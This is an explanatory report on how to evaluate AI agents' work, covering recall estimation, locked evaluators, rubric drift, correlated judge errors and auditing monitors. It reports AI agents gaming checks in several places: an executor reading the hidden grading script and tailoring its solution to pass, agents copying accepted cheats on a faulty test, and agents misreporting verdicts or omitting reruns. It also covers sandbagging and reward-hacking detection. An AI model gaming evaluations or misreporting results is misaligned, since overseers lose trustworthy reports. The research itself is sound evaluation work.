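Spoor and colleagues note that dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one search mostly covers the 1990s and the other the 2000s, they will have few articles in common. An overestimate is less dangerous for a completion report because it leads to extra searching.

Two independent searches can still produce too low an estimate if neither can reach some of the items. Suppose every search can reach only the same 400 of the 1,000 articles. If two independent searches each find 200 of those, they will have about 100 in common, and the estimate will be 400. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, warn that a group of hard-to-find items will make both searchers overestimate the share they have found.

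Webster and Kemp also improve on the simple formula, which predicts no missing items whenever one search finds everything the other found. They estimate the number missed as (n₁ − m + 1) × (n₂ − m + 1) ÷ m. For two identical searches that each find 50 articles, the estimate is 0.02 missing articles, which is still far too low if the archive holds 200.

Two copies of the same model with the same search tool are therefore a poor choice for this method, because they will probably try similar queries and open the same prominent pages. A better pair would search in different ways, with one following the site's own links and the other working from a library catalogue.

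### Estimates of missed studies

Medical researchers have used the method to check systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Spoor and colleagues searched the journal *Diabetic Medicine* for randomised trials, once through Medline and once by hand. The searches found 150 and 123 trials, with 115 in common, so together they found 158 different trials. The estimated total was 160, with an interval of 158 to 164.

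Webster and Kemp applied their formula to a review in which two authors found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. Together the two authors found 271 papers and probably missed about four. But both had searched the same set of roughly 8,000 papers, so the estimate excludes any relevant paper outside that set.

Stelfox and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles*, estimated that a review of trauma care had found 40 of 43 relevant articles. They suggest using such estimates to decide when to stop searching, for example at 80% of the estimated total.

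These figures are reassuring, but nobody knew the true totals, and searches with a shared blind spot would have looked equally good. Bron and colleagues tested a related method on collections where the answer was known. They used Chao's estimator, which works with more than two searches:

estimated total = items found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of items that exactly one search found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If most items turned up in only one search, the searches have probably missed many others.

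In one example, 120 of 2,481 documents were relevant. Five programs took turns choosing documents for a reviewer to read. After 500 documents, they had found 92 relevant ones, of which 40 had each come from just one program and 33 from two. The estimated total of relevant documents was 92 + 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 116, with an interval of 103 to 145. Estimated recall was therefore 79%, close to the actual 77%. Bron and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule that divides by the top of the interval, which would give 63%.

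When some items are harder to find than others, Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the total, so it too tends to make a search look more complete than it is. Bron and colleagues partly guarded against this by having one of the five programs choose documents at random, which gave even obscure ones a chance of being chosen. This required a full list of the documents, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

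### An agent that named the method without using it

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apodex Discovery* an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, that had to estimate how many unique, high-value documents several sources held while reading only small samples from each. The agent had instructions to use capture–recapture, but it mentioned the method without applying it. Instead, it assumed that each source held about 100 documents and submitted a total of 108, with an interval of 75 to 145, when the true total was 1,505.

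A second model then reviewed the record of the run without access to the answer. It found that the agent had downloaded but not used digital fingerprints of the documents, which would have shown when the same document came up twice. On a second attempt, the agent made 450 draws from the largest source and got 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. From these counts, Chao's estimator gave 1,498, the source's exact size.

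The agent's final answer of 2,471, with an interval of 2,129 to 2,813, was still wrong, and neither of its intervals contained the true total. The sampled sources held 2,412 documents of all kinds, so the agent may have estimated their sizes well and then counted nearly everything as high-value. This is a single case, but it shows why an evaluator should check the calculation as well as the name of the method, and why a correct formula for one step doesn't guarantee a correct total.

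### When an agent finds more than expected

An agent's own results can show that an estimated total is too low. Forage's first graphics-card run produced 299 records against an estimate of 254, partly because the evaluator had expected 9 cards in the GeForce 8 series and there were 15. The notes from that run include a rule to investigate such a surplus instead of capping coverage at 100%.

Raising the total to 299 and stopping there would have the same effect as the max rule. The surplus shows that the estimate was too low, but not by how much. The evaluator needs to find out why it was too low, then recheck every series it estimated the same way, including those with no surplus.

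It also needs to check that the extra items are valid. The same run ended with a total of 285, so some of the 299 records were probably duplicates or cards that didn't belong.

The absence of a surplus proves very little. An agent that expects 50 articles and stops after finding 50 will never produce one.

### When the category is vague

Some totals depend on a definition, which more searching won't settle. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of how complete large databases of facts are, asks whether a country's islands include islets and rocks, and whether its cathedrals include destroyed ones.

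For the graphics cards, Xie recommends a statement such as "approximately 270, with 14% definitional ambiguity". This is more honest than a single exact number, but a reader could take it to mean 232 to 308, whereas the Opus runs ended between 265 and 303. A separate total for each definition would be clearer. For example, one total could count a card sold with two kinds of memory once, and another could count it twice. The user could then choose the definition that suits their purpose.

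### What a completion report should state

For the magazine with two independent searches, a sound report might contain the following:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | 328 different articles, with duplicates removed |
| Source of the total | About 1,000, estimated from the site's links and a library catalogue, which had 32 articles in common; no official index found |
| Uncertainty | Roughly 710 to 1,250 if the searches were independent; possibly more if some articles are hard to find |
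| Items excluded | 14 readers' letters, because the user asked for articles |

Based on these figures, coverage is between 26% and 46%. Pages that failed to load are missing articles, so they should stay in the total.

If a report's total comes from a list, the report should include that list. Wang and colleagues describe a clinical safety report for which an agent had to choose which patients to count in the denominator. Its percentages were correct, but it listed only the patients in each numerator, so nobody could recount the denominator. Adding the missing lists helped raise its score from 0.83 to 0.95 without changing the percentages.

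If the evaluator has no register, key, withheld items or second search to draw on, the report should include the number of items found and a note that the total is unknown, but no percentage.

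## Should success criteria be fixed in advance or revised during the work?

An evaluator may find a better source for the total only after the work has started, as when a fuller index raised the magazine's total from 80 articles to 200. The evaluator would have to ignore that index if the total were fixed, but if it could change the total at any time, it could set it to whatever number the executor had already collected.

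Agents that improve themselves over many rounds face the same dilemma. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators improve together. In a more informal account of the project, Iacob and colleagues explain that their searches stalled under a fixed test because strong candidates all scored about the same. But if the test keeps changing, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better work.

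### Locking the evaluator and logging every attempt

The simplest safeguard is to put the criterion in a file that the agent isn't allowed to change. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, does this in *autoresearch*, an open-source project in which an agent looks for better ways to train a small language model. A person writes the instructions in `program.md`, and the agent edits only the training script, `train.py`. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*, `prepare.py` stays the same so that experiments remain comparable. Each experiment gets five minutes of training.

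*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts this design for economic research. The agent proposes a script and the locked evaluator scores it. The loop keeps the script if the score improves, otherwise restores the previous best one, and logs every attempt. A log like this would have shown every rerun in Epoch AI's test, where agents reran experiments and left most of the reruns out of their write-ups.

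Shin's agent had to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single forecast. A simple average of such forecasts is famously hard to beat. The evaluator measured the typical size of the error over 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016, and gave each script only the data available at the time of the forecast. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments between them. After they had finished, Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each search's best method on it once. This was the holdout. The figures below are errors relative to the simple average, so anything below 1 is an improvement:

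| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Two of the methods still did well outside the search data, and one did worse than the average. On the search data alone, Run 3 looked better than Run 1, so a researcher relying on that data would have wrongly chosen Run 3. The evaluator scored the runs correctly and the agent hadn't tampered with it, but after 200 attempts on the same 65 dates, some of the improvement came from fitting those particular years.

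The holdout results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements over the simple average is statistically significant. Shin also points out that the language model may have learned about the years after 2016 in training, even though the data for those years wasn't in its folder.

A locked evaluator enforces only what it measures. Shin's instructions told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged "combining previous near-misses", which made the restriction less clear. Run 2 drifted far from the assigned method and got the best results. Run 3 stayed closest to it and failed the holdout. A user who only wanted accurate forecasts would be happy with Run 2, but one who wanted to know how well the original method could work would not have got an answer, though the log would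 show them when the drift began.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) builds this kind of check into the loop. The agent works towards one set of scores. Every ten iterations, a gate compares results on a separate audit set, and if they are bad, the agent gets a standard notice without numbers. The researchers also keep a "blind" set that no part of the loop reads, and use it to check whether the gate is leaking information. They need it because the audit set affects which changes survive, so over enough rounds the agent could come to fit that set too.

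Human researchers use similar safeguards. Shin compares the loop to a pre-analysis plan, in which economists write down what they will test before they see the results. Clinical trial teams also register a trial's main outcome, such as deaths within a year, in a public database. Outcome switching occurs when the published paper promotes a different outcome, perhaps because the registered one showed no benefit. Registration doesn't prevent a team from changing its outcome, which it may have a good reason to do, but it gives readers a dated record, which helps only if somebody compares it with the paper.

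### When the score chooses the rubric

Fixed criteria may leave out something important. *DecoEvo* gives the example of a rubric for medical answers that covers accuracy and clarity but omits warnings about when a treatment is unsafe. Once the executor writes accurately and clearly, a dangerous answer can get the same mark as a safe one, and more practice against this rubric won't fix the problem.

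A model could improve the rubric during the work, but something has to decide which changes to keep. The executor's score is a bad guide because it rises both when the executor improves and when the rubric gets easier.

*DecoEvo* therefore uses two audits that ignore the executor's average score. In one, an auditor reads the question and the rubric, but no answers, and looks for missing requirements. In the other, the auditor compares two answers that the rubric scored almost equally. It picks the better one before seeing the rubric, then explains what the rubric missed. The system accepts a change to its rubric-writing instructions only if, on held-out questions, the results of at least one audit improve and neither audit's results get noticeably worse.

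The experiment included a useful control. It had the same starting point and the same process for proposing changes, but it kept a rubric change if the change raised the executor's score. These are the results for GPT-4o on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with official rubrics that none of the systems saw:

| Rule for changing rubrics | Official score | Overlap with official rubrics (F1) |
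|---|---|---|
| Never change them | 41.7 | 44.6% |
| Keep changes that raise the executor's score | 40.3 | 38.3% |
| Keep changes that pass the audits | 45.3 | 56.9% |

An executor with no optimisation scored 40.9, so choosing the rubric by score was worse than not optimising at all. It also used nearly twice as much computation as keeping the rubric fixed. By the end, the executor's average mark on the control's own rubrics was 89.1, although its official score had peaked and then fallen. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, this control did worse than the fixed rubric in 13 and worse than no optimisation in seven.

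This is close to a controlled test of what happens when an executor's success determines its criteria, and the process went wrong without any agent having to intend it. However, the models are old, and each experiment used the same model in every role. If neither the executor nor the auditor knows about a drug interaction, the auditor won't notice that the rubric omits it.

### Ten reference items and an outside judge

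The system in *Who Grades the Grader?* builds its measure of quality from small detectors, each for one kind of defect. It tunes the measure to ten reference items and audits it against a held-out set called the anchor.

Zhang and colleagues also guided the same process with correct answers, or the best available rubric, and compared the gains. On programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved measure produced 88% to 110% of the improvement from correct answers or the rubric.

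Removing the safeguards around the reference items reduced the measure to a detector that gave the system no useful information. Even with the safeguards, agents learned to game the rubric for reports. A judge outside the loop caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the revised system's reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. Ten items and an anchor therefore kept the measure meaningful but did not protect it from an executor optimising against it.

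### Holding the evaluator still for a while

The Red Queen system divides a search into periods called epochs. One evaluator grades every agent during an epoch and can't change until the epoch ends. Meanwhile, the system generates replacements and tests them on examples that people have already graded. A replacement takes over only if it scores higher than the current evaluator on these examples, by a cautious estimate that allows for luck.

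When the system replaces its evaluator, it deletes the scores that depended on the old one. Otherwise it would keep ranking agents by the old standard. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

The results are mixed. On Olympiad mathematics, where human marks anchored the grader, the best agent's proofs averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system and 3.73 for a search with a fixed grader. But the panel that gave these marks included the Red Queen system's own grader. Without it, the best agent and the hand-designed system were practically tied, at 4.03 and 4.08. The hand-designed system also earned full marks more often. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the evolving system passed 82.1% of held-out tasks and the fixed one 75.0%, but the official tests stayed in place throughout and the evolving reviewer only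 added a second review.

*Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human-graded examples to check whether an evaluator has changed. Because the examples and their labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the evaluator. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set can miss new mistakes, because an evaluator can keep grading the old examples perfectly while misgrading work from a new version of the agent.

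Iacob and colleagues found a bias of this sort in a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The Red Queen system corrected this by rewarding each new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions on 80% of the labelled papers. It is unclear whether this apparent improvement is real, because nobody had established which of the AI-written papers deserved rejection. The researchers chose equal acceptance as the target, and the human labels can't be used to confirm that choice.

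### Changing the checks but not the requirements

Sometimes an evaluator needs to change how it checks a requirement without changing the requirement itself. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that revises its checks while the user's request stays the same. One task was to produce a budget workbook with correct totals. At first, the evaluator checked only for the expected labels and column headings. It later revised its checks to read the cells and recalculate the totals.

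A revised evaluator replaces the current one only if a reviewer with fixed instructions prefers its findings on the same pieces of work, whichever set the reviewer reads first. The executor's working methods can also change, but only if the new methods produce a fresh result that wins the comparison. An old success that the improved evaluator rediscovers doesn't count. The model's weights, the rule for choosing between results and the rules for accepting changes stay the same.

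Lin and colleagues tested what each part contributed:

| | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Evaluator can't revise its checks | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Evaluator can't gather new evidence | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |

The first two columns show the share of tasks passed, and the last shows an average mark for professional documents. On all three measures, gathering evidence helped more than revising the checks. This fits the signup experiment, where a stronger judge gained little without access to the outcome. Revising the checks added between 1.3 and 2.4 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs, so the benefit is plausible mainly because it appears in all three columns.

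The system rejected 89.3% of the changes to the executor that would have made its work worse. A version of the Red Queen system rejected 71.2%, but this wasn't a fair test of that design because Lin and colleagues were studying agents with no outside feedback and had replaced its human-labelled examples with observations from the task. Their own system has no such examples either, and more than a fifth of the clear changes it accepted made the work worse. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a result that failed. The executor, evaluator and reviewer all used the same model, so they could plausibly agree on a mistake like that.

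### Why the test needs new data

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent that keeps modifying its own harness can trust that a change is an improvement. The central condition is that the gains on tasks the agent used to fail must outweigh any losses on tasks it used to do well. To check this reliably, the agent must test each change on different failures from the ones that prompted it.

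Suppose an agent misreads 20 invoices and adds a rule that recognises those 20. It will now pass all of them, but that doesn't show whether it can read the next invoice. The agent needs a fresh batch of failures to test whether the rule works, and a sample of ordinary tasks to check whether the rule has broken anything. The sample has to be close to a random draw from users' tasks, regardless of what the agent learned while designing the rule. The agent must also decide on the rule and how to test it before the fresh failures arrive.

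After adopting a change, the agent needs a new sample of ordinary tasks, because the old sample records which tasks the previous version failed and has already influenced the choice of the new version.

The guarantee starts from a simple inequality:

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Here L is how much improvements on failed tasks add to the overall average, Z is the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and D is how far scores move on average, up or down, on the tasks it already did well. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change adds 5 points to the overall average by fixing some of them. If scores on the other tasks move by 4 points on average, the overall gain is at least 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 points. If they move by 10 points, the lower bound is −3, so the change might help but isn't guaranteed to.

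The agent has to estimate these quantities, so the rule also subtracts a margin for error. If the conditions hold, a stated limit caps the probability of adopting a change whose real gain is smaller than the calculated minimum. The guaranteed gains add up over many rounds.

This caution can block good changes. In an experiment with data-science programming problems, agents proposed 288 changes, and the validation rule passed only two. Later evaluations on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's proposals met the target. Each setting had only 48 tasks for validation, too few to confirm most of the good changes.

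The theory also assumes that the measure of success doesn't change, so if a language model does the grading, its version, prompt and settings have to stay the same. The guarantee covers the score, which may differ from what the user wants. Cai and colleagues show that if the score can be wrong by up to ε on any result, the guaranteed real gain falls by 2ε. An error of 1 point would wipe out the 1.8-point gain in the example. The single agent in Xie's first experiments overstated its coverage by 84 points, and with errors that large, careful testing against the score can't guarantee any real gain.

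### Who may change the criterion, and on what evidence?

These systems disagree about how much to revise, but they restrict revision in similar ways:

| | What can change | What justifies a change | What neither role can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin's loop | The executor's script | A better score | The evaluator and the later data |
| *DecoEvo* | The instructions for writing rubrics | Audits that ignore the executor's average score | The audit instructions and the official rubrics |
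| *Who Grades the Grader?* | The measure of quality | Agreement with reference items | The held-out anchor |
| Red Queen system | The evaluator, between epochs | Performance on human-graded examples | The human grades and the scoring program |
| *Verify by Doing* | The evaluator's checks | Better-supported findings on the same work | The user's request and the acceptance rules |

The common rule is that a higher score for the executor is never a reason to change the criterion. Any change needs a different reason, which must pass a check that neither the executor nor the evaluator can edit. *Verify by Doing* meets this standard least convincingly, because the model that does the work also interprets the acceptance rules.

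For the magazine, this suggests fixing the definition of an article in advance but allowing the total to change. The user can decide at the start whether readers' letters count and which kinds of source can support a total. The evaluator may then raise the total from 80 to 200 when it finds the fuller index, provided it records both totals and the source. It should also recalculate any coverage it has already reported, for the same reason that the Red Queen system deletes old scores.

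If the executor finds 90 articles, the evaluator has reason to look for a better index, but not to set the total at 90. Forage's evaluator works roughly like this, although only its instructions stop it from copying the executor's count. If the evaluator comes to think the definition is wrong, it should ask the user before changing it.

The user can also withhold some known articles from both agents. If the system reports 100% but has missed any of them, the report is wrong, even if the evaluator had good reasons for each change to the total.

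## How can a separated evaluator still fail?

Withholding known articles from an agent works only until the agent finds out which ones they are. Even a perfectly isolated evaluator can share the executor's blind spots or make mistakes of its own.

### A leak that became a lesson

Forage's first version (V1) made the evaluator's script hard to notice, but the executor could still access it. Xie checked the logs of the V1 experiments and found no breach. Early work on V2 used the same protection, and a log showed that an executor working on one of the mathematics problems had found and run the script. The executor then shaped its solution to pass the script's particular checks.

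The shortcut then entered the notes that Forage passes to later runs. It was written as a lesson that the script looks for a certain item and that the solution should therefore include it. Later executors received this as ordinary advice. They could benefit from the leak without opening the script, so a search of their logs for forbidden access would have found nothing.

Xie excluded the affected experiments from the results and gave each agent its own workspace, which doesn't contain the other's script. He also made the notes append-only, so agents can add to them but never overwrite them. This preserves a record of what earlier agents believed, but it also means later agents can still read a contaminated note. If a later note contradicts it, the next agent has to decide which to trust.

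The notes can also leak information without any breach. Both roles read the whole collection, so if an evaluator records its total, the next executor sees it as well as the next evaluator. Sonnet's runs that ended at 266 had notes of this kind. Giving each role only its own notes would prevent this, but the executor would lose useful warnings from the evaluator, such as which websites block automated visitors.

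Another remedy is to withhold the grading files until the work is over. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for workplace tasks, describes adding them only after the agent's process has closed. This suits a task with one attempt, but in Forage the executor runs again every round and can still learn something about the script from the coverage figures it receives.

Answers can also leak from outside the system. In METR's *Research Update*, an August 2025 study of coding agents, the agents never saw the tests, but several found the finished human solution online because the projects were public. METR excluded those runs. Blocking web access would have prevented this, but an agent that has to collect an archive needs that access.

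### Errors that models share

Two models can make the same mistake without exchanging any information. Researchers measure this with an error correlation, which is 0 if one model's mistakes tell you nothing about another's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

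k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops.

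| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which Kohli cites, found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

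The figures for the three frontier models show what this could mean for an executor and its evaluator. Each was wrong about 8% of the time. If one is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is roughly

0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 0.60

If the errors were independent, it would be 0.08. If the same correlation held between doing a task and judging it, an evaluator of this kind would miss about six in ten of the executor's mistakes. None of these studies tested that, because they used models only as judges.

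The evidence is mixed on whether using a different company's model as the evaluator helps. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main dataset, where the correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

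The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. By a similar calculation, a small model would repeat a little under half of a frontier model's mistakes and dispute about a third of its correct answers. When five small models were added to six frontier models, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier models in the table alone scored 93.3%, although the larger group did better on a second dataset about safety.

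Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. This test can't reveal a blind spot that the examples don't cover, so if every judge has missed the same index, someone still has to find it. Better voting won't fix a blind spot either. Kohli tried established methods for weighting the votes, and even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

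### One accepted cheat

An evaluator's verdict can also influence other agents that read it. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty visible test, so no correct program could pass every visible test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could open a file of teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

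Agents in effect treated the faulty check as permission to cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work and 7% of those working alone. Even without seeing a cheat, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that passing work would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so when their file was empty and nobody had told them this.

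Better checking helped but did not stop the cheating. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents get a method from the file as well as permission. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed agents how to pass it.

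The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so the notes passed on little of the effect. This is consistent with Forage, where later runs faced the same problem and a note about the script's checks was therefore directly useful.

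Warnings worked better when the cheat had not yet been labeled "accepted". When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the file said "accepted". In networks of 256 agents with no labels on submissions, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest ones posted nothing, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

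Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Hidden tests require somebody to know the right answers, which is difficult in an open-ended task. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file seems an obvious further step, but nobody has tested it yet.

These rates probably won't carry over to ordinary work. Most of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the task offered no honest way to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With Luna, cheating spread through the networks on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

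### Catching nearly everything and flagging too much

An evaluator can also fail by accusing honest agents. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models as auditors on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that METR (2025) had published with labels for misbehaviour. METR's best monitors had caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. At the same rate of false alarms, Hall and Thompson's best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms.

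According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, but there would be 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Both can be true, because honest runs usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Here is what an auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would do with 10,000 runs:

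| Runs with cheating | Cheats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 3% | 294 | 485 | 38% |
| 0.8% | 78 | 496 | 14% |

The last row uses the rate Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents cheat less, a larger share of the alarms is false, even though the auditor is no worse. Lowering the false-alarm rate would let more cheats through.

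Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors aren't yet suitable when nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second claim seems too optimistic when cheating is rare. Suppose 0.8% of runs contain cheating and the auditor wrongly flags 6% of honest runs. Anyone who assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% and corrects for it will estimate that 1.9% of runs contain cheating, more than double the true rate.

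The catch rate may also overstate how well monitors detect real misbehaviour. MALT has only 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, and METR found them partly by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores, which favours obvious cases. All the clear sandbagging came from models that METR had instructed to do it. METR warns that a monitor's success on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

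A different approach is to plant an opportunity to cheat in the task, so that a program can determine for certain whether the agent took it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) attributes this proposal to Roth and colleagues, who consider inspecting transcripts afterwards unreliable. This method avoids disputes over false alarms, but it measures only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to plant.

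Auditors also tend to be persuaded by the transcripts they review. METR used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, and Hall and Thompson quote its warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test.

### Correct tests, unusable code

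An evaluator can be independent, honest and accurate about everything it checks and still check too little. METR showed this in August 2025 with an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. METR gave the agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and scored its code with tests written by the developers who had originally done those tasks. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs.

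METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None was ready to use, but only four had passed the tests. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests hadn't caught. METR estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

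Newer models would presumably do much better, and these two projects have unusually high standards, but the weakness in the evaluation doesn't depend on the model. A test suite can't measure whether a manual is clear, and better isolation won't change that. A human reviewer or a model with a rubric can judge such qualities, but this brings back disagreement and leniency.

### When a fixed test is enough

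An isolated evaluator lacks information that it could use, such as whether an executor is stuck or has only run out of turns. On the harder of Xie's mathematics problems, six of 18 runs produced nothing, each time because the executor used up its context on reasoning before it wrote any program. Reporting the executor's resource use, as Xie suggests, would reveal this. But an executor that is making no progress uses resources too, so the figure wouldn't show whether another round was worthwhile.

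A separate evaluator also costs money every time it runs. Suppose it adds $3 to a run, one run in ten contains a serious error, and the evaluator catches half of these. Catching each error then costs $60, before counting the time people spend on false alarms. That is a low price for catching an error in a clinical safety report, but a high one for a list of restaurants. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts cost about $400,000 in model usage, which few organisations would spend on checking an agent.

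For a simple task with a checkable answer, a fixed test may work as well as a second agent. Forage runs cost $3.08 on average, and the task was to collect about 28 proteins from a database where a structured query nearly supplies the total. A short program could run that query and compare the results with the executor's list, provided that someone other than the executor wrote the query and the executor couldn't edit the program.

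Fixed tests have flaws too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* mentions researchers who attacked ten agent benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws, then built working exploits that passed tasks without solving them. Somebody should try to cheat a fixed test before anyone relies on it, and check it again if scores suddenly improve.

### Who should report the final score?

In many of these systems, the same evaluator tells the executor what to fix, decides when the work is finished and supplies the score that the user reads. An evaluator that has guided the work and decided when to stop is a poor choice for scoring the result.

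A run that ends when the evaluator is satisfied also ends when the evaluator is wrongly satisfied. Suppose an executor never produces an acceptable draft, and its evaluator has a 10% chance of passing each bad one by mistake. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a bad draft gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

after n attempts. That is 27% for the three attempts that Anthropic's Outcomes feature allows by default, and 88% for its maximum of 20. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, since a judge that rejects a draft will usually reject a nearly identical one. But the executor revises each draft in response to the judge's objections, which moves it towards whatever that judge accepts, including things it accepts wrongly.

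A second judge that took no part in the run hasn't shaped the draft, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* recommends using a different judge for final results. The choice can matter a good deal. The Red Queen system lost its lead on mathematical proofs once its own grader was removed from the panel.

The final judge needs different evidence or different weaknesses from the first judge. If it shares most of the first judge's errors, it will pass most of the same bad drafts. Its scores also must not guide development. Once a developer reads a score, changes the system and tries again, the next evaluation needs a new judge or new test material.

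The evaluator should also send its verdict straight to the user, because an executor that relays the verdict can misreport it, as some agents in Zhang's study did.

In the magazine example, the first evaluator could use the site's index to identify missing articles for the executor to collect. After the run, a final judge could draw 50 articles at random from a library catalogue that neither agent had consulted and look for them in the collection. If it finds 41, the estimated recall is 82%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 90%, even if the first evaluator reported 100%. The estimate covers only articles in the catalogue, and the two checks would still not detect a missing article that is absent from both the catalogue and the index.
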